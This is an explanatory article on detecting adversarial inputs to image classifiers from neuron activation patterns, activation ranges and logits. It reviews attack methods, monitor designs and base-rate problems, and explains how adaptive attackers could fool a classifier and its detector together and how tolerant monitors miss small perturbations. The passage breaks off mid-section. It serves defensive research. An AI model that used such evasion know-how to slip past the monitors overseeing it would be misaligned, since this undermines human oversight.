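# Detecting adversarial inputs from unusual neuron activations and logits

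## Adversarial inputs, activations, logits and how a detector is judged

An adversarial input is one that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a neural network gives a wrong or forbidden output. The problem first arose with spam filters. By 2004 researchers had shown that a sender could get past a simple filter by altering an email, and in 2013 two groups independently found a general method that also worked on neural networks, according to the US standards institute NIST (2025).

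A developer can retrain a network on adversarial inputs with their correct labels until it resists them. NIST counts such training among the few defences that have held up, but it takes a lot of computing and usually lowers accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs. Alternatively, the developer can leave the network unchanged and add a detector, a procedure that reads numbers from inside the network while it runs and flags the input when they look unlike those that ordinary data produce. The detector has to judge whether to trust the network's answer, but it doesn't need to know the correct one.

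### One image through a small classifier

Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour pictures in ten classes, such as cats. Each picture is 32 pixels by 32, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. A picture is therefore 3,072 numbers, which most researchers scale to lie between 0 and 1.

The classifier passes these numbers through a chain of layers. A layer consists of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the products, and adds one more constant. Training fixes the weights and constants, and they don't change afterwards. The neuron then applies a simple function to the sum, in most of these networks the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

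ReLU(a) = max(0, a)

ReLU leaves a sum of 0.8 unchanged and turns a sum of −1.3 into 0. The result is the neuron's activation, which the next layer takes as input. A neuron is "on" if its activation is above zero and "off" if it is zero, in which case it contributes nothing to later layers. A layer's activation pattern is the list of which of its neurons are on. For every input, ReLU turns off some of the network's neurons, and which ones depends on the input. *NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida and Khan, 2026) therefore describes each input as having its own execution pattern, even though the weights are the same for all inputs.

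The last layer produces one raw score per class, the logit. Logits can be any size and can be negative. To turn them into probabilities that add up to one, the network applies the softmax function, which for ten classes with logits z₁ to z₁₀ gives class i the probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z₁₀))

Suppose there are only three classes, and the cat picture gets logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for truck. The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 1, so the probabilities are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. If the cat logit rises from 4 to 6, the cat's probability rises to 98%. Because the exponential function grows quickly, modest differences between logits can produce near-certainty. Softmax depends only on these differences, so the probabilities don't show how large the logits themselves were.

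### How small is a small change?

An input x′ is usually called adversarial for a clean input x if the network classifies the two differently and the distance between them is below a limit ε. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the common ways to measure that distance. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, so limiting it caps how much each value can change but not how many values change. The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that no such measure matches human perception perfectly.

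The most common limit is an L∞ distance of 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this limit lets each value change by at most 8, or about 3% of the full range. The best-known public ranking of robust image classifiers uses this limit, and researchers still test with it. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, used it for their main tests in November 2026. They also ran tests at an L2 distance of 3.0, which allows a larger overall change. Changing all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8 gives an L2 distance of only about 1.7. The L2 limit also lets an attacker concentrate the whole change on nine values, moving each from 0 to 255.

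*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why a 3% change can matter using only the first step of a neuron's work, the weighted sum. If each of n inputs moves by ε in the direction that increases the sum, the sum grows by ε times n times the average size of the weights. This growth can be large for pictures because they have many inputs. With 3,072 inputs, weights of size 0.01 and ε at 8/255, the sum moves by about 0.96. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out, and would typically move it by about 0.02. This fits the finding from earlier work, reported in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), that adversarial changes fool classifiers far more often than much larger random ones. In that paper's own experiment, some adversarial changes still worked after the pictures were printed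 on an office printer and photographed with a phone, and the classifier got a large fraction of the photographed pictures wrong.

Four attacks are the standard tests for detectors. All of them use the network's gradients, which measure how strongly each pixel value affects the output.

- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, alters the picture in a single step and gives up precision for speed.
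- BIM, the basic iterative method of Kurakin and colleagues, takes many smaller steps and keeps the total within the limit.
- PGD, projected gradient descent, resembles BIM but starts from a random point within the limit.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack, or CW, looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong class of the attacker's choosing.

PGD's reputation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five pictures, and the runs ended at nearly the same loss. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

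A strong attack isn't necessarily hard to detect, though. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, argued that changes of 8/255 are so large that almost any detector will notice them. Their simple detector looked for unusual frequencies in the activations of a CIFAR-10 classifier. Against AutoAttack, a bundle of four attacks that includes two versions of PGD, it missed 0.3% of the adversarial pictures. Against CW it missed 41%, and raised so many false alarms that its performance was close to guessing. So a detection rate means little unless we know which attack produced the inputs and how large its changes were allowed to be.

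### The hypothesis behind the detectors

Detectors that use activations and logits are all based on the assumption that an altered input leads to a wrong answer through internal computations that differ from those for ordinary inputs of the predicted class.

Suppose an attacker has altered the cat picture so that the network classifies it as a truck. The picture still looks almost entirely like a cat, so its activations in the first layers should stay close to those of a cat, but by the last layer the truck logit must be the highest. Somewhere in between, the activations have to shift from cat-like to truck-like, and they plausibly pass through combinations that neither real cats nor real trucks produce. A detector with a record of normal activations for trucks could then flag the picture as unusual for a truck.

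There is decent evidence that neuron activations can reveal adversarial inputs, at least for attacks that take no account of the detector. Ben Hmida and Khan recorded which parts of a CIFAR-10 classifier were active for each input and how they fed into one another, then trained a second network to tell the records of clean inputs from those of adversarial ones. When the training and test inputs came from the same attack, every summary measure of accuracy was above 96%. But their attacks could change each pixel value by up to 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, almost ten times the usual 8/255, which probably made detection easier. Vashagh and Razavi-Far used the 8/255 limit and, for each class, selected up to 256 activations that best separated genuine members from adversarial inputs misclassified as members.

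Still, it is a hypothesis about how attacks behave. A network can produce a wrong answer without unusual activations. Most attacks target only the final output and don't control the activations in between, but an attacker who knows that a detector checks those activations can also try to make them resemble the ones a normal truck image produces.

### Adversarial, unfamiliar or merely wrong

Many of the monitors that researchers now test against attacks were originally designed to detect ordinary mistakes or out-of-distribution inputs. A classifier makes an ordinary mistake when, for instance, it takes a blurred photograph of a cat for a dog. An out-of-distribution input is unlike anything in the training data, such as a church shown to a classifier that knows only animals and vehicles. *Anomalous Instance Detection in Deep Learning* (Bulusu, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes adversarial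 inputs from these cases by the intent to cause harm. It also makes a technical point that matters more for detection: an attacker fits an adversarial input to a particular model, while a church is unfamiliar to any network trained only on animals and vehicles.

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) gives the standard example of a monitor for failures that no attacker caused. The monitor flags an answer as unreliable when the highest softmax probability is low. This probability is a poor measure of confidence. When a network trained on handwritten digits was given random noise, the probability was 91% on average. But it is still useful because it is usually lower for wrong answers than for right ones. Given one correctly and one wrongly classified CIFAR-10 picture, the correctly classified one had the higher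 probability 93% of the time. The monitor did slightly better at telling CIFAR-10 pictures from photographs of unrelated scenes.

Adversarial inputs can make a classifier give wrong answers with high confidence. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a classifier trained on a version of CIFAR-10, it got 87% of the pictures wrong and gave its wrong answers an average probability of 96.6%. A detector that only flags low-confidence predictions would miss such errors. Good results at detecting ordinary mistakes or unfamiliar pictures therefore don't carry over to attacks, and a detector needs to be tested on attacks separately.

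### What the attacker knows

*Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) treats an attacker's knowledge of the classifier separately from knowledge of the detector, because an attacker may know a lot about the first and nothing about the second. A white-box attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its weights. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs, but NIST reports that recent black-box methods usually need fewer than 1,000 queries. A black-box attacker can also prepare an input on a substitute network, and such inputs often fool the real classifier too.

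Attackers differ in how much they know about the detector. An attacker with zero knowledge is unaware that a detector exists. One with partial knowledge knows what type of detector is in use and has to estimate the rest. One with perfect knowledge has the detector's design, training data and output, and can use them to fool the classifier and the detector together, which researchers call an adaptive attack. Most published detection rates come from the zero-knowledge case, and they tend to fall sharply when the attacker targets the detector.

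The adaptive attacker is often unrealistic, judging by one case that NIST describes. Researchers went through 4,600 samples that a commercial system for detecting phishing pages had marked as uncertain, and found 100 adversarial inputs. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using gradients. The argument for still testing against the worst case is that defenders can't choose their attackers and a detector's design may leak.

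### Measuring a detector

A detector typically gives each input an anomaly score, and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. Two rates describe what happens at a given threshold:

- false-positive rate = clean inputs flagged ÷ all clean inputs
- true-positive rate = adversarial inputs flagged ÷ all adversarial inputs

Setting the threshold requires only clean data. Vashagh and Razavi-Far scored clean images held out of training and set the threshold so that 5% of them were wrongly flagged as adversarial. On new clean images, the false-positive rate was between 5.1% and 5.6%.

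A lower threshold raises both the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate, so one pair of rates describes a detector at only one threshold. The AUC ("area under the curve") summarizes performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate. Under the interpretation Hendrycks and Gimpel give, the AUC for attack detection is the chance that a random adversarial input gets a higher anomaly score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. An AUC well below 50% means that the attacks look more normal to the detector than the clean inputs do.

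AUC can make a detector look better than it would be in use, because it gives equal weight to thresholds that nobody would choose. In one adaptive test by Vashagh and Razavi-Far on photographs of house numbers, a detector with an AUC of 71.5% caught only 2.4% of the attacks at a false-positive rate of 5%, fewer than it would have caught by flagging 5% of all inputs at random. Recent papers therefore also report the true-positive rate at a fixed low false-positive rate, usually 1% or 5%.

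The bypass rate measures the same thing from the attacker's side. It is the share of successful adversarial inputs that the detector accepts, counting only inputs that fool the classifier as successful. If an attack fools the classifier 60% of the time and the detector accepts half of those inputs, the bypass rate is 50%, but only 30% of all attempts get through. Lorenz and colleagues report the share of all attempts, so their numbers are directly comparable to bypass rates only if the attack nearly always fools the classifier.

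### Why a 5% false-positive rate can be far too high

None of these measures accounts for how rare attacks are. Suppose that one input in 10,000 is an attack, and that a detector has a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%, which would look excellent in most papers. For every 10,000 inputs, the detector flags about 500 of the 9,999 clean ones and has a 95% chance of catching the one attack. That is about 526 false alarms for each attack caught, so more than 99.8% of its alarms are false.

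Computer security researchers met this problem long before neural network researchers did. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that an intrusion detector is limited more by its false-alarm rate than by the share of intrusions it catches. Most alarms can be false even when attacks are fairly common. In an example from the UT Austin lecture *Intrusion Detection*, 1% of traffic is hostile and the detector is right 90% of the time, so about 92% of its alarms are false.

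The arithmetic supports Axelsson's claim. With one attack in 10,000 inputs and a 5% false-positive rate, a detector that caught every attack would still raise 500 false alarms for each one, hardly fewer than before. Cutting the false-positive rate to 1% instead, with no improvement in detection, reduces this to about 105. To get one false alarm per attack caught, the rate would have to be around 0.01%, a hundredth of the strictest rate that papers commonly report.

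The same detector can be good enough where attacks make up a larger share of the inputs. Among the 4,600 uncertain samples from the phishing system, 100 were adversarial, or about one in 46. On these samples, a detector with the same 95% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate would catch 95 attacks and raise 225 false alarms, fewer than three for each attack caught.

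## On-off patterns of neurons never seen in training

A simple record of normal activations includes which neurons were on but not how strongly they responded. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, used such a record to build a monitor for automated driving, intended to warn when a network has to go well beyond its training data. In their example, the network classifies a scooter as a car, although no car in the training data switched on the same combination of neurons. They didn't design the monitor to detect attacks, but it needs no examples of attacks and should also flag adversarial inputs if they produce unusual combinations of neurons.

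### From training pictures to strings of ones and zeros

To build the monitor after training, the developer runs the training data through the network again, with the weights unchanged, and records which neurons are on in one layer close to the output. Cheng and colleagues chose a late layer because neurons there generally respond to high-level features, so on and off roughly mean that a feature is present or absent. With 1 for on and 0 for off, a layer of 40 neurons turns each picture into a string of 40 ones and zeros.

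The monitor keeps a separate set of strings for each class. A picture's string goes into its class's set only if the network classified the picture correctly. When the network later classifies a new picture as a car, the monitor checks whether that picture's string is in the car set and raises an alarm if it isn't.

The on-off pattern can serve as a summary of how the network handled an input because it determines the formula the network applied. ReLU in effect multiplies each neuron's sum by 1 or by 0. Once we fix which neurons in the whole network are on, only multiplication by constants and addition remain, so the logits are a linear function of the pixel values. In *Dual Graphs of Polyhedral Decompositions for the Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Jamil, King and colleagues (2022) describe how the patterns divide the space of all possible pictures into regions. The network applies one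 linear formula throughout each region, and neighbouring regions differ in a single neuron. Recording only one late layer gives a coarser summary, since many regions share the same pattern in that layer.

Two inputs with the same on-off pattern can get different classes. Suppose the last hidden layer has two neurons, the cat logit equals the first activation, and the truck logit equals the second. Activations of 0.9 and 0.2 give "cat", while 0.2 and 0.9 give "truck", but both produce the pattern 11 because both neurons are on. If even one truck in the training data produced 11, the monitor will accept every picture with that pattern that the network classifies as a truck.

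### Widening the set

Forty neurons allow about 1.1 trillion different on-off strings. MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits that Cheng and colleagues used, has only about 6,000 training images per digit. An ordinary new digit can easily produce a string that isn't in the set.

Cheng and colleagues therefore also accept strings that are close to recorded ones. They measure closeness by Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two strings differ, and let the user choose a limit γ. For each class c, they define the accepted set step by step:

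- Z(c, 0) contains the strings of all training inputs of class c that the network classified correctly.
- Z(c, γ) contains everything in Z(c, γ − 1), plus every string that differs from one of its members in exactly one position.

If a layer has three neurons and a class has the single recorded string 001, then at γ = 1 the monitor accepts 101, 011 and 000 as well. At γ = 2 it also accepts 111, 100 and 010. The monitor is then nearly useless, because only 110 of the eight possible strings would still raise an alarm.

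In larger layers, widening the recorded set covers a smaller share of the possible strings. With 40 neurons, widening turns one string into 41 at γ = 1 and 821 at γ = 2. Even if none of them overlapped, 6,000 recorded strings would grow to fewer than five million, a tiny fraction of the 1.1 trillion possible strings. With 21 neurons, there are about 2.1 million possible strings, and one string grows to 1,562 at γ = 3. A class with 900 recorded strings could then cover up to two thirds of the possible strings, though in practice the widened sets overlap a lot.

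Cheng and colleagues choose γ using labelled validation data, which the network hasn't trained on. They raise γ step by step until inputs that trigger an alarm are also likely to be misclassified. This tunes the monitor to ordinary mistakes, so the best γ for catching attacks could be different.

### Storing millions of strings

A list of every accepted string would soon become too long to search while the network runs. Cheng and colleagues instead store each set as a binary decision diagram, which works like a flow chart that checks one neuron at a time. Consider the set 001, 101, 011 and 000 from the example above. If the first two neurons are both off, the diagram accepts at once, because 000 and 001 are both in the set. If both are on, it rejects at once. If exactly one is on, it accepts only if the third neuron is also on. The two routes to this last case share a single check of the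 third neuron, and this kind of sharing can keep very large sets compact.

Looking up a string takes at most one step per neuron, no matter how many strings the set contains. Widening the set is also simple. For the string 001, ignoring the first neuron gives −01, where the dash stands for either value, ignoring the second gives 0−1, and ignoring the third gives 00−. Together, these three patterns cover exactly the four strings accepted at γ = 1.

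The main weakness is that a diagram can handle only a limited number of neurons, which Cheng and colleagues put at around 200 in practice. A diagram's size also depends on the order of its questions, and finding the best order is an NP-complete problem, as Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) note in a tutorial on such monitors.

For larger layers, Cheng and colleagues monitor only the neurons that matter most for the class. They calculate the gradient ∂n_c/∂n_i, which measures how much the output n_c for class c changes when the activation n_i changes slightly, and keep the neurons for which its absolute value is large. In the last layer before the logits, this gradient is usually the weight that connects the neuron to the class. The monitor ignores all other neurons, so it cannot detect an attack that works only through them.

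The limit of 200 looks optimistic given an outside test in *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019), which used the same two network designs. For a layer of 84 neurons, building the diagram used up the 8 gigabytes of memory before it finished. For the 40-neuron MNIST layer, the monitor took 48 seconds to build and 17 seconds to check 10,000 images. The paper's own monitor, which stores only minimum and maximum activations, took 8 seconds to build and 2 seconds to check the images, while watching four layers instead of one.

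### Results on digits and traffic signs

The MNIST network of Cheng and colleagues got 1.19% of the validation images wrong. They monitored all 40 neurons of its last hidden layer.

| γ | Flagged images, as a share of all images | Misclassified images, as a share of flagged images | Flagged errors, as a share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% |
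| 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% | 16% |

Cheng and colleagues don't give the last column, but it can be calculated from their other figures. At γ = 0, the monitor flags 7.66% of images, and 10.70% of those are misclassified, which is 0.82% of all images. Dividing by the overall error rate of 1.19% shows that the monitor flags 69% of errors. Out of 10,000 images, the network misclassifies 119, and the monitor flags 82 of these along with 684 correctly classified ones. At γ = 2, it flags only 41 correctly classified images but misses 100 of the 119 errors.

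So the monitor's alarms become more believable, but it becomes much less useful for catching errors. Cheng and colleagues emphasize the first effect, pointing out that at γ = 2 the monitor raises no alarm 99.4% of the time and that almost a third of its alarms flag real errors. The 84% of errors it misses would matter more to someone relying on it to catch them.

The second network classifies photographs of German traffic signs into 43 classes and misclassified 3.27% of them. Its monitor covered only the stop sign class and a quarter of the layer's 84 neurons.

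| γ | Flagged images, as a share of all images | Misclassified images, as a share of flagged images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% |
| 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

We can't calculate what share of all errors the monitor flagged here, because the 3.27% error rate covers all 43 signs. But multiplying the two columns gives the share of images that were both flagged and misclassified, which fell only from 3.3% at γ = 0 to 2.5% at γ = 3. Widening the set removed most of the false alarms but few of the justified ones, a much better trade-off than on MNIST. The sample was probably small, though. The percentages are consistent with a set of 240 images. If so, the 54.54% in the last row comes from 6 errors among 11 flagged images, and one fewer error would lower it to about 45%.

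None of these images was adversarial. Cheng and colleagues measured how well unseen patterns predict ordinary mistakes, so their tables contain no true-positive rate for attacks. They do contain false-positive rates, because any alarm on an unaltered image is a false alarm for someone looking for attacks, even if the network misclassified the image. These rates range from 0.6% to 7.66% for digits and from 4.58% to 32.92% for stop signs. If one input in 10,000 were an attack, the setting with the lowest rate would raise about 60 false alarms for each attack caught, even if it caught every attack.

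### What an alarm proves

Cheng and colleagues claim a "sure guarantee" for their monitor, in contrast to filters for adversarial inputs that rely on a second trained component. Such a component can offer only statistical assurance, based on test data that may not resemble real driving conditions. The monitor's set contains the string of every correctly classified training input of the class, so an alarm proves that none of those inputs produced the flagged input's string or one within distance γ of it. They expect this guarantee to make the monitor easier to certify for use in cars.

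The guarantee covers only the neurons' on-off pattern, not whether the network's answer is correct. Even at γ = 2, the network had classified 68% of the flagged digits correctly.

The check also can't confirm that an input is normal. Henzinger and colleagues explain that this limit applies to all monitors that replace the training data with a simpler set containing them. A point outside the set is certainly not in the training data, but a point inside may have nothing to do with the inputs from which the developer built the set. With on-off patterns, an input whose activations have the usual signs but unusual sizes still falls inside the set, as in the example with two neurons. An input can also match a pattern that no training input produced and that was added only when the set was widened.

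In *Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2022) studied such gaps in monitors that store ranges of activations. They searched for combinations of activations that the monitor accepts although they are far from all training data. On digits and traffic signs, the networks made overconfident predictions from these combinations. An input that produced one would suit an attacker well, because neither the monitor nor a low softmax probability would reveal it. It is less clear whether an attacker can create such a picture, and Cheng, Wu and colleagues had practical difficulty generating natural-looking ones.

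### Do attacks leave unusual patterns?

The evidence on adversarial inputs comes from other detectors that use the same on-off patterns. In *SafetyNet*, Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth (2017) had already proposed that attacks work by producing patterns in the late ReLU layers that natural pictures don't produce. They tested this on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their detector has the advantage of learning from the patterns of adversarial pictures as well as clean ones, which the monitor of Cheng and colleagues lacks.

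When the attack was the same in training and testing, this detector did about as well as an earlier one that reads the full activations. This suggests that reducing activations to on and off loses little of the useful information. However, the results depended a lot on the attack. Adversarial pictures that the network misclassified with high confidence tended to have more abnormal patterns. The hardest to detect came from DeepFool, an attack that changes a picture just enough to move it into another class. DeepFool's pictures were also harder to detect when there were more classes. Lu and colleagues attribute this to there being more nearby wrong classes that a picture can reach without strange activations.

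To find which neurons respond differently to attacked pictures, Jamil and colleagues compared the on-off patterns of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier with more than six million ReLU outputs, on 50,000 ImageNet pictures and on versions altered by FGSM. No single neuron was on for all the clean pictures and off for all the altered ones, or the reverse. For the neurons that best separated the two groups, the share of pictures that switched them on differed by about 60 percentage points.

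They then classified pictures by a vote among selected neurons. They chose neurons that were in one state, on or off, for at least a set share of clean pictures and in the opposite state for at least the same share of adversarial ones. When that share was 77%, five neurons qualified, and their vote was right for 83% of the validation pictures. Lowering it to 54% let in far more neurons and raised accuracy to 91%. The detector then caught 96% of the adversarial pictures and flagged 14% of the clean ones. On previously unused pictures, its accuracy was 90%, and a repeat with a different set of attacks gave 91%.

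This is decent evidence that on-off patterns carry a signal about attacks, but not that the 2018 monitor would detect it. Jamil and colleagues needed adversarial pictures to choose their neurons, and got their best results by combining many weak indicators from all 17 ReLU layers. A decision diagram with 200 neurons from one late layer can use few of these indicators, and someone choosing neurons by gradient would have no reason to select the ones that react to attacks. A false-positive rate of 14% is far too high for most uses. Jamil and colleagues also leave open whether their detector recognizes adversarial pictures in particular or anything out of distribution.

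### A monitor that tolerates small changes

Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, returned to the method after using such monitors on a laboratory race track, where tiny changes in daylight caused false alarms. Cheng considers a false alarm rate of even 1% unacceptable for automated driving, and widening the set with validation data didn't solve the problem.

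The new construction asks which patterns a training input could have left if it had been slightly different. The developer chooses a largest change Δ and a layer at which it applies, possibly the input itself. For every monitored neuron, an algorithm then calculates a lower bound l and an upper bound u that hold for all changes up to Δ. With a threshold of zero between off and on, the rule for each neuron is:

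- record 1 if l is above zero, because the neuron is then on in every case;
- record 0 if u is zero or less, because the neuron is then off in every case;
- otherwise record a dash, which means that the monitor accepts both values.

Suppose a neuron has weights of 0.5 and −0.4 and receives inputs of 0.6 and 0.5. Its sum is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. If each input may change by up to 0.1, the sum can move by at most 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.4) = 0.09. It stays between 0.01 and 0.19, so the monitor records a 1. If each input may change by up to 0.2, the sum can fall to −0.08, so the monitor records a dash. For later layers, the algorithm uses these bounds as the input ranges. The resulting bounds are conservative because they allow for every neuron reaching its worst value at once.

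A training input that leaves 1−−0 adds four strings to the set. The decision diagram handles this easily by not testing the two middle neurons. Hamming widening allows a fixed number of differences anywhere in the string, whereas this method allows them only at neurons that a small change might switch. Cheng also describes a finer version that uses two bits per neuron to divide each neuron's activations into four intervals instead of two.

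Cheng proves that an input never raises an alarm if it is within Δ of a training input in every coordinate of the chosen layer. On the race track, the false-positive rate fell from 0.62% to 0.125%. Detection of Cheng's unfamiliar scenes, including darkness, a construction site and ice on the track, stayed about the same. Some other monitors had no false positives but raised hardly any warnings.

### Does the tolerance let attacks in?

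The monitor certainly misses some attacks. When Δ is applied to the input, the condition in Cheng's proof is the L∞ limit that defines most adversarial inputs. If Δ is 8/255 and an attacker alters a training picture by no more than that, the monitor cannot raise an alarm, even if the network now classifies a cat as a truck. The proof covers any change within that limit, whether it comes from the lighting or was calculated to cause an error.

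In the earlier example of a neuron with 3,072 inputs, an attacker could move the sum by about 0.96 with changes of 8/255. A monitor that covers all changes of that size must also cover the attacker's, so it records a dash, meaning either on or off, for any such neuron whose sum lies within 0.96 of zero. If 10 of 40 neurons in the monitored layer get a dash, each training input adds 1,024 strings.

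Two design choices can limit the damage. The first is to keep a separate set of strings for each class, as the 2018 monitor does. Cheng's 2020 monitor, as described, keeps one set for all training data. With separate sets, the monitor would compare the altered cat with the strings of trucks, and the guarantee would cover only pictures close to a truck from the training data, so an alarm would again be possible, though not certain. The second is to apply Δ at a later layer. An attack that changes the pixels very little may have changed the activations by more than Δ by then, and the guarantee would no longer prevent an alarm. A harmless change in the light might have the same effect, which would bring back some of the false alarms.

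Attackers will more often alter a new picture than one from the training data. If the altered picture is further than Δ from every training picture, the proof doesn't apply, so the monitor may still flag it. But the set now contains many more strings that the altered picture's on-off pattern could match. Cheng ran no attacks, so we don't know how many would get past the monitor. The 80% reduction in false alarms helps drivers but is little evidence of security.

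### Distances instead of diagrams

Olber, Radlak and colleagues (2022) argue in *Detection of out-of-distribution samples using binary neuron activation patterns* that the 2018 method is too inefficient for any modern network. Their detector replaces the decision diagram with a plain array that holds the pattern of every training picture, and uses a graphics processor to compare a new pattern with all of them. The anomaly score is the Hamming distance to the nearest stored pattern, so the developer can set a threshold afterwards instead of getting a yes-or-no answer at a fixed γ.

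The detector also shortens the patterns of convolutional layers. In image classifiers, these layers apply the same small filters across the whole picture and produce one grid of activations per filter. The detector keeps only the largest activation in each grid and records a 1 if it exceeds a percentile the developer has chosen. A layer with 512 filters then gives a string of 512 bits instead of several hundred thousand. The detector can combine several layers by adding up their distances or by taking a majority vote.

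In 308 experiments with different combinations of image collections, the detector averaged an AUC of 91.4% at recognizing out-of-distribution pictures with one standard network, against 88.4% for the best competing method. With a second network it averaged 85.7%, against 85.6% for its best competitor. It took 8 milliseconds per picture with the first network and 15 with the second. Some individual results were weak. For example, when the first network was trained on CIFAR-10, the detector's AUC was 83.6%, while the best competitor reached 91.5%. Olber and colleagues used out-of-distribution pictures to choose the layers and thresholds, but these pictures were different from those in the final test.

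These experiments settle the question of scale but not whether the method detects attacks, because Olber and colleagues tested unfamiliar pictures, such as clothing shown to a network for digits, and no adversarial ones. An adversarial picture starts out as a normal one, so its pattern may be much closer to a recorded pattern than an unfamiliar picture's would be.

*TERMon* (2026) describes a monitor that relies even less on individual neurons and is designed for small devices that run AI models locally. It reduces each input to eight numbers, taken from the input, the activations and the output probabilities, and converts them into a short code. It then compares the code with a pattern for the predicted class, derived from clean data. A second stage adds up the flags from successive inputs to detect persistent faults. This can reduce false alarms when a device has a lasting fault, but it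 is of little help against a single adversarial picture, which the first stage would have to catch.

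## Ranges that each neuron stayed within during training

On-off patterns discard the size of every activation. A monitor can keep some of this information by recording the lowest and highest activation of each neuron for each class in the training data. It then checks whether a new input's activations stay within those limits.

### Boxes around clusters of activations

The 2019 monitor of Henzinger and colleagues checks whether each neuron's activation stays within its training range for the predicted class. In their small example, the monitored layer has two neurons, and five training inputs of one class produce the activations (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.30), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.30) and (0, 0.39). The first neuron ranges from 0 to 0.04 and the second from 0.27 to 0.39. If the network assigns a new input with activations of 0.40 and 0.48 to this class, an on-off monitor would accept it, because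 both neurons were also on for the first training input. The range monitor would reject it, because 0.40 is ten times the first neuron's maximum.

The ranges form a rectangle for two neurons, or a box with one dimension per neuron for more. A single neuron outside its range triggers an alarm.

One box per class can enclose a lot of empty space. For example, some people write a seven with a crossbar and others without, so the activations for sevens might form two separate groups. A box around both groups would also include the space between them. Henzinger and colleagues sort the activations of each class into clusters and draw a box around each cluster. They add clusters until another one brings little improvement. A new input passes if it falls into any box of its predicted class.

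The developer can enlarge the boxes to reduce false alarms. In one test, with a network trained on five of the ten MNIST digits, enlarging the boxes by 9% removed all false alarms. Henzinger and colleagues also tried a tighter shape that limits how pairs of neurons vary together. Boxes on four layers detected more unfamiliar digits than this shape did on one layer, raised fewer false alarms, and took 2 seconds instead of 121.

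All of these tests used classes that the network had never seen in training. None of them used adversarial inputs.

### Bell curves instead of extremes

A minimum or maximum depends on a single training input, so one unusual image can permanently widen a neuron's range. Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues avoid this in *Gaussian-based runtime detection of out-of-distribution inputs for neural networks* by calculating the mean and standard deviation of each neuron's activations for each class. Their monitor treats an activation as normal if it lies within two standard deviations of the mean, a range that includes about 95% of activations if they follow a bell curve.

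Ordinary inputs will then often push some neurons out of their ranges. In a layer of 40 neurons that vary independently, two would be out of range on average, and all 40 would be in range only 13% of the time. The monitor therefore counts the neurons that are within their ranges and raises an alarm if there are too few.

On MNIST, this monitor detected 73.5% of unfamiliar digits when it monitored only the last of the eight hidden layers, but 44.6% when it monitored only the fifth. Combining the last four layers raised detection to 80%. The monitor mostly matched or beat the boxes, and was clearly better on CIFAR-10. However, Hashemi and colleagues warn that both monitors sometimes miss too much or raise too many false alarms for industrial use.

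The bell-curve monitor does not account for how neurons vary together, which the box monitor's clusters partly capture. Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2024) combined the two monitors in *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces*. They sorted the activations into clusters, then calculated the means and standard deviations within each cluster. They tested the monitors on inputs that the network misclassified, with thresholds set so that 10% of correctly classified pictures raised an alarm.

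On CIFAR-10, the combined monitor flagged 21.7% of the misclassified test pictures, against 10.8% for the earlier bell-curve monitor. With random black and white specks added to the pictures, it flagged 26.2% of the errors, against 5.6%. The earlier monitor flagged fewer than 10% of the errors in seven of the eleven categories, so flagging a random tenth of all inputs would have caught more of them. The combined monitor never flagged more than 39% of the errors on CIFAR-10, but it flagged between 39% and 97% on traffic signs.

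A monitor's performance against attacks is hard to predict from such results. *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) compared 19 monitors and found that none did well on every kind of unusual input. The best monitor for detecting noisy digits was among the worst at detecting digits with inverted colours.

### Counting the neurons out of range

Rossolini, Biondi and Buttazzo tested ranges against attacks in *Increasing the Confidence of Deep Neural Networks by Coverage Analysis* (2021, revised 2022). They used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grayscale images of clothing in ten classes. Their simplest method, single-range coverage, records a minimum and a maximum for each neuron and class, as a box does, but tolerates some neurons being out of range.

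The ranges come from a trusted set of training pictures that the network classifies correctly with a softmax probability above 0.9. Leaving out the other pictures keeps doubtful ones from widening the ranges. This set contains 59,309 of the 60,000 training pictures for MNIST and 52,680 of 60,000 for Fashion-MNIST.

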